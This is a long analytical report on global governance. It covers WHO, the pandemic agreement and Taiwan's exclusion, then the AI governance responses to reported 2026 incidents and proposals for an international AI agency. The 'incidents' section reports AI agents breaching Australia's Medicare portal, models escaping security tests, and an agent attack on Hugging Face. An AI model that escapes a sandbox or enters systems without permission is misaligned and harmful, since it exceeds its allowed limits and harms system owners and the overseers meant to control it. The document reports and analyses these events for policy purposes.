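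At the end of 2026 the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex remains unfinished. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that negotiators were converging slowly at the September round, where the draft still left open whether to exclude influenza viruses. After two more weeks of talks, negotiators said on 13 November that they still aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They will meet again in January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

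### Taiwan's eight years as an observer

In 1972, after the UN had recognised the People's Republic as the only representative of China, the World Health Assembly gave China's place in WHO to Beijing. This left Taiwan, which has its own government and about 23 million people, without a place in the organisation. SARS reached Taiwan in March 2003, but WHO did not send experts until May.

After Ma Ying-jeou became Taiwan's president in 2008, relations with Beijing improved. In 2009 WHO's director-general invited Taiwan to the Assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan needed a new invitation each year and received eight, the last for May 2016. That month Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusted, became president. WHO has not invited Taiwan since, and the Assembly has repeatedly declined to debate proposals by Taiwan's allies to bring it back.

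Taiwan's supporters point out that the regulations set a goal of "universal application for the protection of all people of the world". Beijing answers that Taiwan is part of China, which already belongs to WHO. Taiwan could still send information to WHO, as it did by email on 31 December 2019. Taiwan later said the email's mention of isolated patients was a warning that the disease could spread between people, while WHO said the email contained no such warning. Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, so its exclusion evidently did not prevent a good response. It had learned from SARS not to wait for WHO, and a less prepared territory might have suffered more from being excluded.

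### The American withdrawal

The United States was WHO's largest funder. President Donald Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Trump ordered the withdrawal again when he returned to office in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19, its susceptibility to political influence and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice.

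Leaving WHO did not automatically release the United States from the organization's health regulations. According to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025), the State Department said the 2024 amendments would bind the country despite the withdrawal. The government rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they could interfere with its right to make its own health policy. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that WHO cannot order lockdowns.

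The United States can still obstruct health negotiations elsewhere. In September 2026, American and EU objections stopped the UN from adopting a non-binding declaration on pandemics, according to Fakti.bg's *US and EU block declaration on future pandemics*. The United States objected in part to the proposed exchange of virus samples for vaccines, tests and medicines, although it would not have to take part in the exchange. The General Assembly may consider the text again in December.

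### What universal membership cost

A body open to all states is not necessarily slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also open to states generally, and its members agreed on the Chernobyl conventions within months. But those conventions covered only reporting and emergency help. The Pandemic Agreement, which has taken far longer, involves deciding who gets scarce vaccines and who pays. Indonesia's dispute, which concerned a single disease, took more than four years to settle.

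The Chatham House study of past crises attributes the slow response to COVID-19 partly to governments disputing the origin of the virus and blaming one another for its spread. The financial crisis, by contrast, hit all the major economies in similar ways. A smaller group that included both the United States and China would have had the same dispute.

Universal membership has probably reduced WHO's candour more than its legal strength. WHO cannot punish a member that breaks the rules, but neither can the Financial Stability Board, which limits its membership. However, WHO depends on its members for access and money, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. This dependence also helps to explain Taiwan's exclusion.

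Governments have also tried smaller groups. Eight countries and the European Commission founded the Global Health Security Initiative in 2001, with WHO as an observer. In 2014 the United States and about two dozen partners began the Global Health Security Agenda, which helps countries build the capacities that the regulations require. The Agenda had grown to 70 countries by 2021, but the Panel found that partial membership had limited its effect. A club of vaccine-making countries could probably have settled the terms of the annex faster, but it would still have needed samples from countries outside it, which could refuse, as Indonesia had already done.

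## What governments and AI companies set up after the AI incidents of 2026

Before the AI incidents of 2026, governments and companies had several groups that dealt with advanced AI, but no agreed rules for an emergency. None of those groups had formed in response to a major incident. When COVID-19 appeared, by contrast, governments already had a health agency and rules about who must report an outbreak.

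### The groups that already existed

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that attended included the United States and China. Around the time of the summit, Britain opened an AI safety institute and the United States announced one, and other countries followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and China did not join.

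Members of the network test the same models and compare their methods. They cannot order developers to do anything, and no member has to give another access to a model. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

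AI companies had their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only developers of the most capable models may belong. The Forum funds safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses in their models. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States, it does not inspect or grade its members.

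The newest bodies are the UN's scientific panel of 40 experts and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and 170 countries took part, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay wrote the article with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, with whom he led the Dialogue's work on safe AI. They complain that the scientists and the diplomats still work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another, and want the panel's evidence to have a formal route into the talks before next May.

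Governments usually build institutions only after a disaster. These groups are exceptions, but they required little of their members, and all of them exist for research and discussion.

### The incidents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In the incidents that most alarmed governments in 2026, agents entered other people's computer systems without permission.

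- June: an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".
- Summer: an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and hacked the model host Hugging Face. By 6 August OpenAI had described how several agents coordinated during the attack, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported.
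- By the end of September: Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into outside systems. Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model went beyond its limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The known harm was small, so these incidents resemble the Morris worm more than Chernobyl. Their effects were also spread over several months, whereas a reactor explosion happens at a specific time and neighbouring countries can detect it themselves. Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents came from the companies, which chose when to release it, and the Medicare breach could not have influenced governments that had not heard of it.

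In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Any account of what governments did next has to separate the effect of these warnings from that of the breaches.

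### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the talks would cover how to improve AI governance. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure what the talks and the visit's other new channels would achieve.

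When American and Chinese officials met the weekend before Xi's return visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the Chinese to set up a way for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Officials from the two countries had already spent a day discussing AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the meeting before Xi's visit their first AI dialogue.

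The White House published its agreement with China late on 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed both parts of the agreement the next day in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

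Neither the U.S. nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The nuclear notification treaty of 1986 specified both.

The definition matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack. An American company's model attacked another company and did no known harm in China, so the US government could reasonably have thought it had nothing to report. The Chinese government might still have wanted to know that a model could do this. In the Medicare case, Australia's government needed a warning, but Australia is not part of the channel.

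A crisis hotline also depends on the other side answering. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use such a line in a crisis.

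Trump limited the arrangement from the start, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to share its technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Other countries have no way to join the dialogue, and stated US policy is against giving them one.

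### From Shenzhen to Miami

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. What they agreed on AI is known from three separate accounts:

- The Chinese summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
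- Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA.

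In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The 2026 military understanding extends this to military decisions in general, but it rests on one minister's account of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

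The United States and China kept competing during the talks. On the day the leaders met, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted there, thinks the summits served Xi's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". That may be a fair criticism of the talks on trade concessions, but regular talks are part of what makes a warning channel usable.

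The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way.

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at a summit, but it is unlikely to create a similar body for AI in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Washington had cut back the agenda by July, and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington also chose not to invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which both have seats on the FSB.

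### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI company that belongs to Musk's SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies promised four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
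2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes what does not.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

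The White House announced the dates two months later, when officials met the six companies on 3 December. Each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

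An outside auditor is the most useful of the four layers because developers otherwise judge their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Unless the companies agree on a common approach, each can choose and pay its own auditor, and two audits may not be comparable. Company accounts once had the same weakness. Enron's auditor earned large consulting fees from the company before Enron collapsed in 2001. The following year Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the accord gives nobody a similar job.

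The accord has no foreign members, although people worldwide use the six companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon, two members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Smaller American developers had already complained, Nolan reported, when the White House met the leading AI companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about its rules for new models and kept those rules private.

The administration's rules have shifted. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a move away from this, towards lighter regulation. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 9 October the task force said that developers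 must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A reporting duty would go further than the accord, but developers would report to Washington and not necessarily to the country where the harm occurred.

### The companies' own standards body

In July Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

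FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with public powers. It writes rules for its member brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, so a firm that thinks its competitors have treated it unfairly can complain to the government.

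The planned AI body would lack that government backing. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

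A developer that disliked a test result could leave such a body and keep selling its model. The American nuclear operators' institute was also voluntary, but the regulator and the utilities' insurer backed it. The AI body would need similar backing, such as from large customers or insurers that insist on its approval.

Membership was already in dispute before the body was formed. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that guardrails were needed and wrote that the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

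Gomez has a commercial interest, but tests designed by the three largest developers could easily suit companies of their size, because running thousands of tests costs a small firm proportionately more. A standards body could also give rivals a reason to discuss when each will release its next model, which competition authorities would normally want to know about. A purely private body would lack both the legal defence that Congress gave the International Energy Agency's oil advisers and the federal oversight that FINRA has.

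Senator Bernie Sanders objected more broadly, arguing that binding international rules should replace voluntary industry standards. Altman responded to the fears by saying that accidents with any new technology are unavoidable and that companies should report them openly and learn from them. The Medicare breach weakens the case for leaving that to the companies.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of AI companies, some in Paris and some by video. Macron said afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026): independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and more accountability for developers.

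A smaller number signed the resulting text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, gives the full list:

- governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
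- civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

Companies signed on the same footing as governments. Among the bodies in banking, oil, nuclear power, health and computer security, only the computer security forum FIRST had allowed this before. Hugging Face signed, as did OpenAI, whose model had attacked it that summer.

The signatories of the Paris Call pledge to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to develop information sharing and early warning. Developers are to disclose known risks and be able to interrupt their models, and a public directory would hold non-sensitive test results. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Paris Call has no power over anyone yet, and it is not a coordinating body because it has no permanent office.

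The United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris Call. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries might reasonably monitor models in different ways. The call remains open to new signatories, so those who were asked and have not signed have chosen not to.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum (by 2024) | White House accord | Planned standards body | Paris Call |
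|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | no | no | no |
| Nvidia, xAI | no | yes | no | no |
| Cohere, Hugging Face, Mistral AI | no | no | no | yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all four, and no Chinese developer belongs to any. The Australian government, which was the target of the Medicare breach, signed nothing in Paris and so has no part in the year's new arrangements.

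### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. In September the institute learned that these agreements guaranteed little.

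Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chairman of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold them back from the British until American authorities had tested them.

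A senior American official confirmed the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with de Zoete's letter, which said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps the policy only set the order of testing, and the British had to wait their turn. The Indian Express notes in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

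The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. The next day, 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to reach it. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

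Washington had a reasonable argument for going first, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is worth stealing and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But that risk is a reason to vet other testers rather than make them wait. The British institute had tested such models for years, and a second team may find dangers that the first one missed.

Both countries founded the network of AI safety institutes, but this made no difference because membership doesn't include a right to test models. Teams applying to FIRST know the admission rules, as does India in applying to the International Energy Agency. Britain had no published rule to satisfy and no body to appeal to, so it relied on lobbying. The British announcement left the position of the network's other governments unresolved, and they have less to offer Washington than Britain does.

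Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards for frontier AI and to make this the main theme of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 includes the United States, which had cut off British testers' access to new models.

### Did the incidents cause these steps or speed them up?

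Each new arrangement had a forerunner.

| Arrangement | Announced | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | 25 September 2026 | Geneva talks, May 2024; agreement to hold talks, May 2026 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | seven companies' promises to the White House, July 2023; order on pre-release review, June 2026 |
| Companies' standards body | 15 September 2026 (plan confirmed) | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 |
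| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Seoul summit commitments, May 2024 |

The US-China dialogue could not have been a response to the summer's breaches, since the two leaders agreed to it in May. Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find software flaws on a new scale may have contributed to it. The incident channel is more likely to have been a response to the breaches. China's May announcement mentioned only a dialogue, and the United States pushed for an alert system in September, after several companies had admitted losing control of agents. Still, hotlines between rivals are an old idea. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so officials could have thought of another without the Hugging Face incident.

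The accord's wording is evidence that the incidents directly affected it. Its signatories promised that their models would not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which closely matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed, as Infosecurity Magazine observes. The accord's other commitments were older. In July 2023, seven companies, including four of the accord's six signatories, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models internally and externally before release.

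Trump went from talking about "hoaxes" to signing the accord in 15 days. The breaches had been accumulating since June without producing an accord, but Coxon's resignation and Amodei's appeal came in the same month as the signing, and an election was five weeks away. The warnings and the election probably did more than the breaches to determine the date, while the breaches supplied some of the content.

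The standards body is the clearest case of an existing plan that public alarm made easier to announce. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing it before Amodei's appeal of 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts that crises help existing proposals in this way. But a ready-made plan may not fit the problem very well. A body that tests models before release would not necessarily have caught agents that escaped while their developers were still testing them.

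The Paris Call goes back to the Bletchley series of summits. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of those four signed the Paris Call. The two sets of promises differ, but the comparison suggests that the incidents did not make companies more willing to join international agreements. If anything, the breaches made the subject more important to governments while Washington was telling its companies to be wary of foreign oversight.

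Washington and Beijing would probably be in talks even if the breaches had never happened, and the three companies might still be planning a standards body, though perhaps a year later. The accord's clause on hacking and the task force's demand for incident reports seem less likely without the breaches. Neither addresses the delay in the Medicare case, in which a government waited about three months to learn that a foreign company's agent had been inside its systems. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts comes closest, but it has no deadline, and OpenAI is the only party to the Medicare breach that signed it.

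## Proposals for an international AI body and who would belong to it

Australia did not sign the Paris Call in November, but its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already signed a more ambitious text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting. It has 22 signatories and raises the idea of a new UN institution for AI. Others have proposed bodies that would start with the two leading AI powers, or with American allies and their companies.

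### Open to every state: the call by Finland and Norway

The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

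Bank supervisors organised after the Herstatt bank failed, and governments negotiated the nuclear conventions after the Chernobyl explosion. A capability threshold would let states meet because of what a model can do, before it has hurt anyone. But nobody has said which capabilities would count or who would measure them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' call creates no agency and no duty to test, so governments would still have to negotiate those details.

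The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both the president and the prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the Commission
- Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific: Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- the Americas: Canada

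None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed the call. Of the six governments in the Paris Call, all but France, which hosted the Paris meeting, had already signed this one.

None of the six companies in the White House accord has its headquarters in a signatory country. The EU can regulate them when they sell in Europe, but the other signatories have little power over them. An institution of these states could write standards, but it could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories without the consent of their governments. This is the strongest objection to the proposal, and adding signatories without frontier developers would not resolve it.

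The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call. On 23 November, in Bridgetown, Barbados, he added a deadline, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Governments wrote the Chernobyl conventions, which were much narrower, in less than a year.

### Who briefed the Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. As a former OECD official noted, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and government when company chiefs briefed the Council on the dangers of AI in September 2026. No trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation spoke at the briefing.

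The Council's members can invite anyone they consider competent to inform it, and their choices have varied. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the outside speakers were Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2025 the outside speakers were two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi.

Governments had good reason to hear from private companies in 2026 because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, these companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. But some of them had lost control of their agents that summer, and three of them were planning their own standards body that month. A government that relied on their briefings would have learned about the breaches from the firms responsible for them. The International Energy Agency avoids some of this difficulty by having oil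 companies advise under set rules.

The US government objects to giving any such forum authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of the technology. American companies lead the field, so global rules would bind them more than anyone else, and Washington can regulate them at home if it wants to. That argument does not help Australia, whose Medicare portal an American company's agent breached. But that same week Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to enforce the ban on biological weapons. An agreement on one narrow danger might therefore succeed where a general regulator would not.

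### An atomic energy agency for AI

In mid-2023 academics, companies and public figures, including Guterres and the Pope, suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but few explained how it would work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tries to do so in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's two aims of spreading the benefits of a technology and checking that nobody develops it dangerously.

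Belfield proposes building the agency in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and compare results, and then turn their best methods into common standards. The agency would later check whether governments and companies followed the standards, starting with published documents and ending with visits to data centres. Inspectors might also use remote checks, such as sending a coded question to randomly chosen chips and seeing whether they respond in time. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not. The test would show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing.

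A second agreement would give countries a reason to join by allowing only those whose regulation met the agency's standards to import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

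Critics of the atomic analogy made three points, which Belfield tries to answer:

- Governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield expects independent testing to supply the evidence.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI model is only software. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, so inspectors can watch that step, much as they watch uranium enrichment.
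- The IAEA has failed. Belfield thinks most assessments are favourable, and notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

His answer about software is persuasive as long as dangerous models need huge data centres. He accepts that his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need. He does not discuss another weakness of the analogy, which is that the IAEA's inspectors mainly look for nuclear material diverted to weapons and its safety standards are voluntary. The AI incidents of 2026 were safety failures, so an agency with the IAEA's actual powers might have done little about them.

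The more immediate objection to Belfield's proposal is political. Its first stages depend on safety institutes testing the same models and sharing their findings, but Britain's institute has already found that the US government can interrupt its access. The proposal also requires the United States to offer chips as an incentive to comply, whereas it now restricts them to stay ahead of China.

### A council of two: the United States and China

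The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to stop the most advanced AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a narrower meaning than the Trump administration's, which covers AI in general.

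Scher and colleagues propose that an Executive Council of the United States and China run the agreement. New policies would need the consent of both countries, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The two could add members to the Council or invite other governments as observers, who would join discussions and receive sensitive information. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because the two countries dominate frontier AI and because a small council can change rules quickly. They also think neither country could solve the problem alone. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

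The limits are based on the number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine all the code and data. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield describes as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Several models from 2025 were already above the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

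Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 16 H100s running continuously would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could hardly train a banned model in secret on a cluster of the permitted size.

The calculation holds only if algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need 81 times fewer, and the same 16 chips could train it in about nine days. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because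 probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They think the halt might last decades and admit that no government is ready for it. They also list its drawbacks, including giving up the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. In their view, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, an estimate they say many experts accept, justifies the halt despite these drawbacks.

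The strongest objection is that the United States and China, whose consent matters most, would each have to accept terms they now refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot allow outsiders to examine confidential models, yet this draft would station American inspectors beside them. The voting rules are also flawed, because the Council must approve surprise inspections and its decisions need consensus. Under that general rule, either country could block an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence services. Other countries would live under limits they had no vote on, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions or attempts to disrupt their projects. In the 1950s, India objected to the nuclear agency's rules even though they gave it a seat on the Board.

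### Allies and companies first

Belfield also proposes a joint project to build frontier models that would include the United States and allies such as Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would be partners. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the United States and a group of allies, whose rights depend on what they pay. He thinks AI is too important militarily for a project that includes rivals, and calls one between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable".

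Rising cost is the main reason for the project. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The allies would share the cost and bring resources the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. If Washington excluded them, they could threaten to start their own project, although he doubted that Asian allies would risk losing American military protection.

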